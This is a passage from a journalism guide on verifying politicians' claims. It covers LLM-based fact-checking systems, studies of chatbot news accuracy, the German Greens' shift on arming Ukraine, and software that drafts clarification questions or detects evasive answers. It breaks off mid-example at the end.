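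The dates are also a problem, because the transcripts are from 2025 and the three laws are from 2016, 2020 and 2021. If the promises came from those transcripts, ministers made them years after parliament passed the laws, and the promises may have been about something the laws were never meant to do.

"Deferred" is still a useful category for journalists because it shows them which document to look for next. One article of the labour law left its details to a joint ministerial decision due within six months, which the researchers say had not appeared when they did their analysis. The model compared promises only with the laws, so it could not be used to check whether ministers had since kept a deferred promise by issuing the decision. A reporter would have to search the government gazette for that decision before saying that a minister had broken a promise.

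## Using language models to judge whether a claim is true

Journalists can rely largely on a politician's own record to check whether she has contradicted herself or broken a promise, but they need other evidence to check her claims about crime or taxes. Language models that can search the web now gather such evidence and propose a verdict. Full Fact does not use them to decide what is true, but researchers have built several systems that do, and anyone can ask a chatbot whether a politician's claim is true.

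### From a claim to a verdict

Suppose a candidate for mayor says in a debate, "They've doubled since he cut 500 officers." The software first restates this as a claim that makes sense on its own, "Burglaries in the city have doubled since the mayor cut 500 police officers." It also needs the date of the debate to look for figures from the right period.

Next, the software splits the claim into parts that it can check separately. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (Trinh, Nguyen and Hy, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a sumo wrestler's career started in 1989 and ended in 2011 because of match-fixing. The paper's system splits this into four parts: the man was a sumo wrestler, he fixed matches, his career started in 1989 and it ended in 2011. None of these parts covers why his career ended, so all four could be true even if he retired because of an injury. The candidate's claim raises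 the same problem. Burglaries may have doubled and the mayor may have cut 500 officers, but she also implies that the cuts caused the increase, and the software won't check this unless it lists the causal link as a separate part.

The software then writes several search queries for each part. Trinh and colleagues' system takes the first ten Google results for each query, and some other systems search again if the first results are missing something. One of these is *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025), which is unrelated to Newtral's claim-matching tool of the same name. It uses Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and correctly judged 76.4% of the claims in AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real-world claims. Earlier systems built on much larger models, LLaMA 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, did worse. A newsroom could run such a small model cheaply, but the system got almost a quarter of the benchmark's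 claims wrong.

Searching well for evidence seems to matter more than reasoning well about it. Chen and He (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, gave AI agents the public guidelines of AFP Fact Check, the fact-checking service of the French news agency. The agents could consult the guidelines while looking for evidence, while reaching a verdict, or both. Using them for both worked best, but most of the improvement came from using them in the search.

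The software also has to judge each source. Trinh and colleagues' system uses ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades publishers. It drops publishers that the website rates as having a poor or mixed record on facts, or as firmly left or right. Among publishers without a rating, it gives more credit to web addresses ending in .gov, .edu or .org. This rule is risky for political claims, because a ministry's website may contain both official statistics and press releases that repeat the minister's claim.

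Finally, the software combines its judgments on the separate parts and either writes a verdict with links or gives no verdict. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that searches and calculates for up to eight rounds, then returns a verdict, its confidence and a grade for its sources. A newsroom could hide verdicts below a chosen confidence level, but this helps only if the system's more confident verdicts are more often correct.

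A model can reach a correct verdict despite an earlier mistake, for example by finding an irrelevant article and then guessing correctly. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore tests models separately on splitting claims, finding evidence and reaching a verdict.

### RealTiCheck and claims less than a day old

Most benchmarks use old claims, about which plenty of evidence exists, but a journalist covering a campaign often has to check a claim on the day a politician makes it. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes RealTiCheck, a system built for this situation. It searches the web for news about a claim and uses language models to judge whether each article supports it.

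RealTiCheck had a macro-F1 score of 0.81 on existing benchmarks. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each possible verdict, so a system cannot score well by getting only the more common verdict right.

Much of this performance came from discarding evidence. Limiting the search to mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, keeping only relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%. Relevance therefore mattered more than the publisher's reputation, since even a reputable newspaper's report on burglaries in another city doesn't help check the candidate's claim.

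The researchers then compared RealTiCheck's verdicts with those of seven professional fact-checkers, whom they hired for six days to judge 174 claims published within the previous 24 hours. The fact-checkers used the evidence available at the time, so the results measure how closely the system agreed with professionals within a day of publication, and later evidence could prove both wrong.

RealTiCheck labels each claim as either supported or not supported by the evidence. Its precision for the "support class", the claims it labelled as supported, was 0.88, which means that fact-checkers agreed with 88% of those labels. This figure does not measure its precision in flagging false claims.

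Articles about the same claim often disagree, so the system uses an evidence threshold, which is the share of the evidence that must support a claim before the system labels it as supported. If 8 of 20 relevant articles (40%) back the candidate's figure on burglaries, the system labels the figure as supported with a threshold of 25% but not with one of 75%. A simple majority rule often did worse than a threshold chosen for the purpose.

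At a threshold of 75%, the system had a precision of 0.88, so it was usually right when it called a claim supported, but a threshold this strict also rejects some claims that deserve the label. A threshold of 25% gave the best balance between precision and recall, with an F1 of 0.83 for the support class. F1 rose to 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, so some of the remaining errors may be due to hard cases rather than flaws in the software.

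The 75% threshold is better for alerting journalists to doubtful claims. A claim then goes unflagged only if most of the evidence supports it, and an unnecessary alert wastes only a few minutes. The same threshold suits published verdicts that a claim is supported, but 12 in every 100 of these verdicts are wrong, which is too many to publish without a person checking them. The 25% threshold suits sorting a large batch of claims for later work, where wrongly passing a claim is about as bad as wrongly rejecting one.

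Neither setting justifies publishing that a politician said something false. "Not supported" covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that nobody has reported on yet, and the support-class scores do not show how many of each there were. If a newsroom used the label as a first sign of falsehood, the lower threshold would be safer, because a claim would get the label only when less than a quarter of the evidence supported it.

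A newsroom that gives the system mainly dubious claims should expect a higher share of errors among the claims the system rates as true than the researchers found, because more of those submitted are likely to be false to begin with.

### The case for letting AI check first

Some fact-checkers think software should now make the first attempt at every check. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes an agent he built after eight years of work on automated fact-checkers. In November 2026 he collected 82 new photographs from X and left the agent to check them overnight. By morning it had finished or nearly finished.

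One post paired two pictures and presented the older one as Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez buying a video game together in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the children and found the publisher's announcement that this version would not go on sale until June 2005. Caulfield says even an experienced fact-checker would struggle to find the release date.

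Another post showed President Kennedy having a back brace fastened and said the brace had caused his death. Caulfield spent half a minute running the picture through a detector for SynthID, a hidden watermark in AI-generated images. The resulting check found that someone had made or edited the picture with AI, that Kennedy did wear a brace, and that its role in his death is disputed. A single verdict of "fake" would have misled readers about the brace.

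Caulfield bases his argument partly on how fact-checkers spend their time. Many of the 82 photographs were old fakes or variations on them, and a fact-checker can spend an hour on a subject before discovering that a colleague has already covered it. Software can check every item for earlier coverage, including items a newsroom would otherwise ignore. He expects that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will supervise a process that AI largely carries out.

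Caulfield's test cannot show how often the agent is wrong, because he built the agent, judged its work himself and published no count of errors. He read all 82 checks and called them brilliant, but he does not name the model behind the agent. He says the results need human validation, and the time the agent saves depends on how long that takes. Confirming a release date is quick, but a journalist who has to rebuild the reasoning behind a verdict on tax policy may save little time.

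Photographs are also relatively easy to check, because an earlier copy can often show whether someone altered the picture. There may be no such decisive document for the candidate's claim about burglaries, and the answer may depend on which crimes and years the checker counts.

### How accurate AI assistants are on news and politics

Most people who ask a language model about a political claim use a general chatbot instead of a system like RealTiCheck. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues spent two weeks in February 2026 asking six chatbots that could search the web 2,100 multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC News reports. For some days, they also asked four of the chatbots questions that contained a false premise.

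| Chatbot | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct despite a false premise | Noticed the false premise | Answers with a source link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | – | – | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | about 55% | 80% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | – | – | 86.2% |

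Four of the six answered over 90% of the ordinary questions correctly, which supports Caulfield's view that software can do useful first checks. But these questions were multiple choice, and when the researchers removed the answer options in a one-day test, accuracy across the six fell from 87% to about 70%. The lower figure is the better guide, because politicians' claims do not come with five possible answers.

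The false-premise questions are closer to political fact-checking. One was about the share of policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, that the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported a figure of 53%, but it came from the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that answered 53% without correcting the source would have attributed a critic's estimate to the think tank behind the plan.

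A journalist can reduce this risk by asking whether burglaries have doubled instead of why they have. But a model can detect a false premise and still answer incorrectly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false premises but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, sometimes because it failed to find the correct fact. The companies have since released stronger models, so these scores may understate current performance. The false-premise test was small, with 100 questions per model, all in English.

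Later tests in 2026 produced mixed results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI failed 90% of the election answers, but that figure also counts answers it considered biased or badly sourced, so it is not a factual error rate.

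Chatbots did better in a test by NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign governments, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The AI summaries above search results did worse but still rejected the stories more often than not.

In the most recent test, researchers working for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good asked ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews practical questions about voting in the November 2026 midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report on the study, gives an average error rate of 13.9% for answers collected in October. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude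 was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

A year earlier, the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, had run a larger study with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources and 20% had major problems with accuracy. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

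The EBU's 45% and the voting study's 13.9% do not show that error rates fell in a year. The EBU counted missing attributions and other faults as well as wrong facts, while the voting study asked about rules and dates that officials publish. Such questions are also easier to settle than most political claims, since a voter-registration deadline has one correct answer in each state, but the question of whether a government has "cut taxes" may have several.

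### What goes wrong and how to notice it

Suzgun and colleagues sorted the 1,497 errors in their main test by cause. In 39% of cases, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in another 33% it had found a related source with different details. It had misread the correct source in only 3%. When a verdict looks suspicious, it therefore makes sense to check the evidence before the argument.

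A link can lead to a real article that does not support the verdict. In the February test, GPT-5 gave a link in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth of six for accuracy, and the researchers found no significant relationship between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was right. Even a model given the correct document can add information that the document does not contain. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard from October 2026 on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI made this kind of error at rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a text. Journalists can check a citation by opening the link and finding the sentence to see whether it contains the fact, which is simple but takes time.

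Researchers have begun to score citations separately. In a 2026 competition, programs wrote complete fact-checking articles from a claim, a verdict and a set of documents. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) explains that the organisers measured whether citations were accurate and whether they were complete. Because the programs were given the verdict, a high score would show that a program can document a conclusion, but not that it can reach the right one.

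Circular sourcing is harder to spot because every link may be genuine. Suppose nine newspapers repeat a figure from a ministry's press release, and the statistics office has published a table that contradicts it. Nine of the ten sources support the figure, so the claim passes a 75% agreement threshold. If the software counts the nine newspapers as one source, the evidence is evenly split and the claim fails. *GauntletScore* describes a checker that applies this rule. A reporter can suspect circular sourcing when several articles share wording or an oddly precise number, and none names a source other than the politician.

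Political groups can also create sources that appear independent. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports on a NewsGuard audit of 168 election answers from seven chatbots. In 48.2% of the answers, the chatbot cited at least one website that resembled a local newspaper but had political ties. The chatbot told the reader that a site was partisan in only one answer. NewsGuard sells reliability ratings for news sites, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but a newsroom can easily test the finding by looking up who owns the sites its own tool cites.

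A reporter can spot outdated figures by comparing the date of the politician's statement, the date the source was published and the period its data cover. Suzgun and colleagues attributed only 1.8% of errors to confusion over time, but they think the true share is higher because many of the "related but different" sources were also from the wrong date. It is also a mistake to judge a claim by figures published after it was made. If a minister correctly quoted the latest unemployment rate in March, a figure published in June does not make her wrong. When Trinh and colleagues tested their system on old claims, they blocked search results from after a set date, and a newsroom tool should be able to do the same.

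Some systems treat missing evidence as a sign that a claim is false. Trinh and colleagues' system returns "not supported" both when sources contradict a claim and when it finds too little reliable evidence. If a councillor says that a school closed for two days because of a broken boiler, there may be no article about it, and her true statement will get the same label as an invented one. Journalists can recognise this error when the explanation names no source that contradicts the claim. Local politicians are more exposed to it because failed searches in the February test were concentrated on local details and little-known people.

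A checker can be given a third verdict, "not enough evidence", for claims it can't judge true or false. As another safeguard, *GauntletScore*'s checker accepts that a source contradicts a claim only when two separate readings agree. General chatbots, by contrast, now decline to answer less often. The Decoder reports that the ten leading chatbots in NewsGuard's audits declined to answer 31% of prompts in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had gained web search. Over the same period, the share of answers containing false information rose from 18% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) gives rates of 57% for Inflection and 47% for Perplexity. Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17%, while Claude's did not change. Some of the prompts assumed that a false claim was true or tried to get around the chatbots' safeguards, so ordinary users would probably have seen fewer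 errors.

Publishing a fact-check does not reliably stop language models from getting a claim wrong. Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave it false information about claims circulating online, both before and after it had written about them. A newsroom can avoid some of these errors by using claim-matching software to search its own fact-checks before it lets a model search the wider web.

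### When the verdict depends on the definition

A politician can also mislead with a correct number, and a tool that only looks for a matching figure will approve the claim. Suzgun and colleagues found a related error in which chatbots correctly answered a slightly different question from the one asked. For example, one used a figure for crude oil imports when the question was about all imports.

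The candidate's claim that burglaries have doubled shows why this matters. The figures below are invented.

| Year | All burglaries | Burglaries of homes |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4,000 | 2,600 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 900 |
| 2025 | 3,000 | 1,500 |

The candidate is right that burglaries doubled between 2021 and 2025, from 1,500 to 3,000. But many voters would take her to mean burglaries of homes, which rose by 67%. In 2025, there were 25% fewer burglaries overall than in 2016, and 42% fewer burglaries of homes.

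The choice of starting year matters most here. In 2021, many people were still at home because of the pandemic, which made burglary harder, so part of the later rise may be a return to normal. The candidate would still have a good reason to start in 2021 rather than 2016 if the mayor took office and cut the 500 officers that year, but the pandemic makes it hard to blame the cuts for the rise.

A language model that searches for "burglaries doubled" will probably find an article that uses the same starting year as the candidate, and label the claim as supported. If it finds a ten-year chart instead, it may label the claim false. Running the model again might produce the other verdict, and the journalist would not learn from either verdict that the disagreement is about dates.

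The software would be more useful if it listed the plausible definitions and periods before searching, then calculated the result for each. It could show the journalist all four percentages with a link to the police data. She could then ask the candidate's office which figures it used. If the office says it used the change in all burglaries since 2021, the article can report that the number is correct, that the comparison starts from a pandemic year, and that the city still had a quarter fewer burglaries than in 2016.

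## Turning a flagged contradiction into a clarification question

A journalist can ask a candidate which burglary figures she used without accusing her of anything. It is harder to ask fairly about a contradiction, because the question implies, often in front of an audience, that the politician is unreliable. If the journalist has misread either statement, asking the question spreads the mistake.

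*The Reasonableness Of Retracting A Standpoint In A Political Interview* (Andone, 2010) gives three conditions for a fair accusation of inconsistency. The interviewer must be justified in attributing both positions to the politician, and must make clear what the politician should respond to. The politician must be free to reject the accusation. To know whether the attribution is justified, a journalist has to check the tool's flag against the original statements before drafting a question.

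### Checking the flag: the German Greens and arms for Ukraine

One of the real cases in Sagimbayeva and colleagues' paper is the German Greens' change of position on arms deliveries. The case shows how much two short quotations can leave out. In the first, from the party's website, the Greens reject "arms deliveries to war and crisis zones". In the second, the Greens' leader answers "Exactly" when an interviewer asks whether there will be no backing down on arms deliveries to Ukraine.

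The journalist first opens both original sources. The party edited its web page while the researchers were writing their paper, so a reporter who follows the link may not find the quoted sentence and will need a saved copy, for example from a web archive. The edit also makes the text harder to date. The old wording was still online well after Germany had begun to arm Ukraine, so the party may have already dropped that position without updating the page.

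The next step is to read the text around each quotation. The full German passage, in the paper's appendix, includes a sentence that the shortened version omits, in which the Greens support every country's right to defend itself under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. A Green politician could argue that arming a country under attack follows from that right. The conflict remains, since the next sentence still rejects arms deliveries to war zones, but the party had two principles that supported different responses once Russia invaded. In the interview, the interviewer said "no backing down" and the politician agreed, so an article that quoted her as saying those words would be wrong.

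The journalist then confirms who was speaking and when. The shortened version calls the speaker the Greens' leader, but the appendix identifies her as Annalena Baerbock, the foreign minister. The website text came from the party's parliamentary group. The two statements therefore come from a group of legislators and from a minister in a coalition government that had changed course as a whole. Associated Press' *Germany's move to help arm Ukraine signals historic shift* (2022) describes the decision to send anti-tank weapons and missiles as the end of Germany's long-held refusal to export weapons to conflict zones. The interview is probably the one with the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, dated 14 October, that the German Federal Foreign Office published in English as *Our arms deliveries are protecting human lives* (2022).

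To show that Baerbock changed position, a journalist needs an earlier statement of her own. Interfax-Ukraine's *Giving weapons to Ukraine by Germany to endanger Normandy format* has one from before the invasion, when she said it was not the moment to change Germany's course on weapons by 180 degrees. Other Greens were less firm, and Ukrinform's *Germany’s top diplomat dodges question on defensive arms supply to Ukraine* notes that Robert Habeck, who led the party with her, had suggested in May 2021 that Germany supply defensive weapons.

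Before asking for clarification, the journalist also checks whether the politician has already explained the contradiction. Baerbock gave her explanation on 27 February 2022, three days after the invasion began, in a *Statement by Foreign Minister Annalena Baerbock at the special parliamentary session* (2022). According to Euromaidan Press' *War in Ukraine has rewritten Germany’s political ideology* (2022), she said that a country must sometimes turn its foreign policy by 180 degrees, and that now was the moment. Shortly before, she had used the same image when refusing to send weapons. Members of parliament questioned her about the arms shipments again in April, and she said in her *Opening statement by Foreign Minister Annalena Baerbock* (2022) that she did not want to give quick, easy answers.

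The reports of her February speech also show why the original German matters. Taipei Times (2022) reports her saying that "if" the world is different, politics must be different too, while Euromaidan Press uses "when". The German word "wenn" can mean either. The difference is small here, but in a promise, translating "wenn" as "when" could turn a condition into a commitment.

The journalist can now try to state the conflict in one sentence: "The Greens' parliamentary group rejected arms deliveries to war zones, but a Green foreign minister supported them for Ukraine after Russia's invasion." A reader can check every part against a document. If the sentence is only accurate with a phrase such as "in effect" or "basically", the conflict probably depends on the journalist's interpretation, and it is better to ask the politician what she meant before suggesting that she contradicted herself.

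Finally, the journalist decides whether the conflict matters to the public. It is more likely to matter if it concerns a decision the politician can still influence, if voters may have relied on the earlier position, or if nobody has explained the change. Arms for Ukraine clearly mattered, but by October 2022 Baerbock's explanation had been public for almost eight months, so a story presenting her new position as a discovery would have been unfair. A reporter could reasonably ask her whether the Greens' old rule still applied to other wars, which was less clear.

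### Three ways to ask

| Type | Question to Baerbock |
|---|---|
| Loaded | "Why did you betray the Greens' pacifism by sending weapons into a war?" |
| Vague | "How has your party's thinking on security developed?" |
| Clear | "In a copy of its website saved on [date], your parliamentary group rejected arms deliveries to war and crisis zones. In October 2022 you agreed that there should be no backing down on arms deliveries to Ukraine. What changed?" |

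The loaded question assumes that the Greens were pacifists, although the website supported the right to self-defence. It also assumes that the change was a betrayal. Baerbock would have to dispute both assumptions before she could explain the change, and viewers might mistake her corrections for evasion.

The vague question is polite but does not mention a contradiction. She could answer it by talking about European defence for two minutes.

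The clear question gives both positions and their dates, so she can dispute the record if it is wrong. It separates the interviewer's words from hers and attributes the website text to her parliamentary group rather than to her. "What changed?" implies that something did, but because the question includes both positions, she can still answer that nothing changed and explain how they fit together. If the journalist is unsure whether the positions conflict, "How do these positions fit together?" is more neutral.

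The question also contains only one request. A reporter who added "and does the old rule still apply, and will you apologise to your voters?" would let Baerbock answer only the easiest of the three.

### Drafting questions with a language model

A language model can write several versions of a question in seconds. The closest published test of this is a 2025 competition in generating critical questions, which expose weak assumptions or reasoning in an argument. Thirteen teams built systems that read a short contribution to a debate and produced three questions about it (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task*). The texts came from American presidential debates, a BBC radio programme and online discussions.

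Journalists who specialise in misinformation had labelled a large set of reference questions. They marked a question "useful" if its answer could challenge an argument in the text, "unhelpful" if it was valid but unlikely to do so, and "invalid" if it could not be used to challenge an argument. Software gave each new question the label of the most similar reference question. When no reference question was similar enough, the organisers judged the new question by hand if it came from one of the best entries.

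The final test had 34 texts, and each system wrote 102 questions. The winning system scored 67.6%, with 69 useful questions and 33 that were not useful. The better of the organisers' two simple baselines, a small Google model with basic instructions, scored 52.9%, and the lowest-ranked team scored 38.2%. The winner used GPT-4o, so current systems may do better. Several teams found that the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the instructions, but that larger models brought surprisingly little improvement.

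The winning team, Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025), had one model write eight questions and another choose the best three, as described in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*. In a test with small, freely available models, 59.3% of the questions the second model chose were useful, compared with 55.9% of those picked at random. A perfect choice, made using the labels that marked which questions were useful, would have raised the share to 93.5%. The eight drafts almost always included three useful questions, but the second model was poor at recognising them. A journalist who knows the subject can probably choose better, so it makes sense to ask for eight drafts and pick one by hand.

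The errors were often about context. In one short text, Hillary Clinton said she had not supported a trade agreement once its terms were clear, but did not name it. Many systems made up which agreement she meant. In other texts, the debate's moderator was speaking and challenging Donald Trump. Many systems wrote more questions challenging Trump, although the task was to question the moderator's argument. A model that received the Baerbock interview could similarly attribute "no backing down" to her.

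One team tried to prevent both errors by removing speakers' names and letting the model use only points it had extracted from the text. This worked on those errors, but the team came last overall. A newsroom should keep the names, since a clarification question depends on who said what. It can still tell the model to use only the facts supplied, and it can then check every name, date and premise in the draft.

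Other drafts were too general. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) lists generic questions among the common failures, along with concepts that are not in the text, flawed reasoning, and questions that only test reading comprehension. A generic question such as "What evidence supports your position?" could be put to almost any politician on any subject. Some of the competition's teams gave their models templates based on common types of argument, such as an appeal to expert opinion. The templates tended to make questions more useful but also more alike, so the winners used them for only half of their drafts.

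A question that counted as useful in the competition may still be a bad interview question. One example that the organisers label useful asks how a speaker defines "sufficient surpluses" and how one would measure them, so a politician could answer only the easier part. The systems also worked from a single text and tried to undermine its argument, while a clarification question compares two statements and should allow for a good explanation. The 67.6% is therefore a rough guide to how many drafts will be relevant, but a poor guide to how many a reporter could read out unchanged.

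In the Greens' case, a journalist could give the model both full passages, with their speakers and dates, and Baerbock's speech of 27 February. The journalist could then ask for eight versions that each quote both positions, contain one question and make no claim about motives. The model could also list the most likely replies so the journalist can prepare for them.

### Follow-ups

Politicians often avoid questions, so a journalist should prepare follow-ups as carefully as the opening question. Peter Bull's research, cited in *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), found that politicians gave explicit replies to only 39% to 46% of questions in televised interviews, compared with 70% to 89% for non-politicians.

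If the politician denies the earlier statement, the journalist needs the original wording at hand. For example, if Baerbock said that the Greens never rejected arms deliveries in principle, the journalist could read out the full sentence from the saved page and ask, "What is wrong with that reading?" She could then fairly point to the sentence about self-defence, or she could dispute the accuracy of the saved copy.

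Denials are often less direct. In December 2007, the BBC's Jon Sopel told Alan Duncan, a Conservative spokesman, that his support for nuclear energy conflicted with something he had said earlier. Duncan replied that it was unhelpful "to get hooked on two words" and that his policy had always been the same. Andone, who analysed the exchange, argues that this reply made it harder for Sopel to continue without seeming to nitpick. She also thinks Duncan relied on an unstated distinction between nuclear policy, which he now supported, and nuclear practice, which he claimed to have opposed. Sopel could have asked about the distinction directly: "What did you oppose then that you still oppose now?"

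If the politician says that circumstances changed, the reporter should ask which circumstances and why they mattered. That explanation is often true, as it was for the Greens, but politicians can use it to excuse almost any reversal. The reporter could say, "There had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014. Why did the 2022 invasion change your position when that war had not?" Baerbock could reply that a full-scale invasion is different, or that the earlier policy was a mistake. Voters would learn more from either answer than from "the world has changed". The reporter could also ask about future policy, for example, "Does your party still reject arms deliveries to other war zones?"

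If the politician talks about something else, the simplest follow-up is to acknowledge what she said and repeat the question: "You have explained why Ukraine needs weapons. Does the rule still apply elsewhere?" Some evasions are hard to notice at the time. *Answering without answering*, a study by Gabrielsen, Jønch-Clausen and Pontoppidan of 14 press conferences, describes "shifting", in which a politician appears to accept the question but replaces its critical part with something more favourable. For example, a minister asked whether she has broken a rule on arms exports might explain in detail how carefully her department checks each delivery. A reporter who has written down what the answer must contain is more likely to notice that it is missing.

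### What research on press conferences shows

The form of a question affects how easily a politician can avoid answering it. *Journalists' questions in political press conferences* (Lomelí Hernández, 2023) summarises a study of two Swedish press conferences about scandals. Open questions gave the politicians more room to explain themselves and repair their image, while yes-or-no questions were harder to handle because fewer replies counted as an answer. This suggests starting with an open question, such as "What changed?", to let the politician explain, and then using a yes-or-no question to establish her current position. Starting with the yes-or-no question would be tougher but less fair if the journalist doesn't yet know why she changed her mind.

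Follow-up questions can also reveal that a politician's position is inconsistent. Another study in Lomelí Hernández's review examined a press conference at which reporters asked President Trump about the 2017 violence in Charlottesville. Trump first said he had not taken a position because he had lacked the facts. As the questions continued, he condemned neo-Nazis and what he called the "alt-left", but excluded other right-wing protesters from blame. The researchers concluded that the questions made his inconsistency visible. A single case does not show how often follow-ups have this effect.

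Even if a politician doesn't answer a follow-up question, asking it puts the omission on record. Viewers can see what the politician still has to explain, and other reporters can ask the question again. This matters at a press conference, where each journalist may get only one turn and the next journalist may change the subject.

Journalists do not always press for explanations. Lomelí Hernández analysed 21 press conferences about COVID-19, held by seven institutions, and found that reporters mostly asked for information. They became more critical when the health crisis was mixed up with a political one. Nord, in *And then a question to Anders Tegnell…*, studied 20 Swedish press conferences on the pandemic and found that critical questions were relatively more common early on than later. Asking for information may be more useful during an emergency. But a contradiction that appears late in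 a long crisis may get less attention than it would have at the start. A tool that keeps the earlier statements available could help with that.

### Detecting evasive answers

Software can also assess the answer. For *I Never Said That* (2024), Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues collected questions and answers from interviews with American presidents and created categories for how clearly each answer responds to the question. They later used both for CLARITY, a 2026 competition in detecting evasive answers.

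*ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), one team's account of its system, shows how nine types of answer fit into three levels of clarity. The answers below are invented replies to the question "Does your party still reject arms deliveries to other war zones?"

| Clarity | Type | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "Yes, Ukraine is the only exception." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "I see no other country where we would do this." |
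| Ambivalent | General | "We always weigh such decisions with great care." |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "Outside Europe, yes." |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | "Export rules matter, which is why the last government's record was so poor." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "Our soldiers deserve better equipment." |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I won't speculate about future decisions." |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | "I don't know what the party will decide." |
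| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Which war zones do you mean?" |

These labels describe whether an answer contains the information requested, not whether the politician is honest. An explicit answer can be false, and a minister who says she doesn't know may be telling the truth. A minister who asks "Which war zones do you mean?" may be responding sensibly to an unclear question.

The collection has 3,445 questions and answers from 287 interviews with George W. Bush, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden between 2006 and 2023. Reporters often asked several things at once, so the researchers had ChatGPT split these questions and match each part with the relevant part of the answer. Three trained annotators, supervised by a political scientist, checked the result against the original interviews and labelled the answers.

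The annotators almost always agreed when telling clear replies from clear non-replies, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score fell to 0.71 for telling clear replies from ambivalent ones, and to 0.43 for telling implicit answers from general ones. Better software will not settle whether a vague answer implies a "yes", because that is partly a matter of interpretation.

For the competition, the organisers added 237 questions and answers that participants had not seen. They scored systems by macro-F1 because the categories differ greatly in size. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that 59% of answers in the training data were ambivalent, 31% were clear replies and 10% were clear non-replies. A program that called every answer ambivalent would be right 59% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.25.

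| Task | Best system | Organisers' best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels of clarity | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Nine types of answer | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Team TeleAI won both tasks. Its system first identified the type of answer and then derived the level of clarity from it. The level is still correct when the system picks the wrong type, as long as that type belongs to the same level as the right one. For example, a dodging answer mislabelled as deflection is still classed as "ambivalent".

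A score of 0.89 is good enough to help a journalist search a long interview for answers that deserve a follow-up. It slightly overstates the system's performance, because two people labelled each new answer and the organisers accepted either label when they disagreed. The second-placed system scored 0.85, and many ordinary trained classifiers scored about 0.75. The score of 0.68 for the nine types is too low for a newsroom to publish that a politician "deflected" or "dodged" based only on the software's output.

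The systems also read only text, so they miss hesitation, tone and gestures. They were trained on interviews with American presidents, who may avoid questions differently from a British minister in Parliament or a mayor on local radio. *PolERo* (2026) provides 3,574 labelled examples from Romanian politics, which can be used to test for some of these differences. Thomas and colleagues warn against using the results as stand-alone evidence about politicians. If a program labels an answer evasive, the journalist should read the whole exchange, check whether the question was clear, and quote the answer so that readers can judge it themselves.

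A simpler test of a politician's answer about a contradiction is to try to write down, after the interview, which position the politician now holds. This test follows from Andone's argument that a politician who accepts the criticism should give up one of the conflicting positions altogether. If the journalist cannot write down a position, the question is still open. If Baerbock had said that her party no longer rejected arms deliveries to countries under attack, she would have resolved the conflict, whether or not voters liked the new position.

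### The right of reply in writing

Many contradictions are found when no interview is planned, or involve a vote too old for anyone to explain on the spot. The journalist then has to write to the politician before publication. Offering this right of reply can prevent a false accusation, which may also have legal consequences, and often produces an explanation missing from the records.

Take the member of parliament who says she wants more money for the police but voted against the last increase. A reporter could write:

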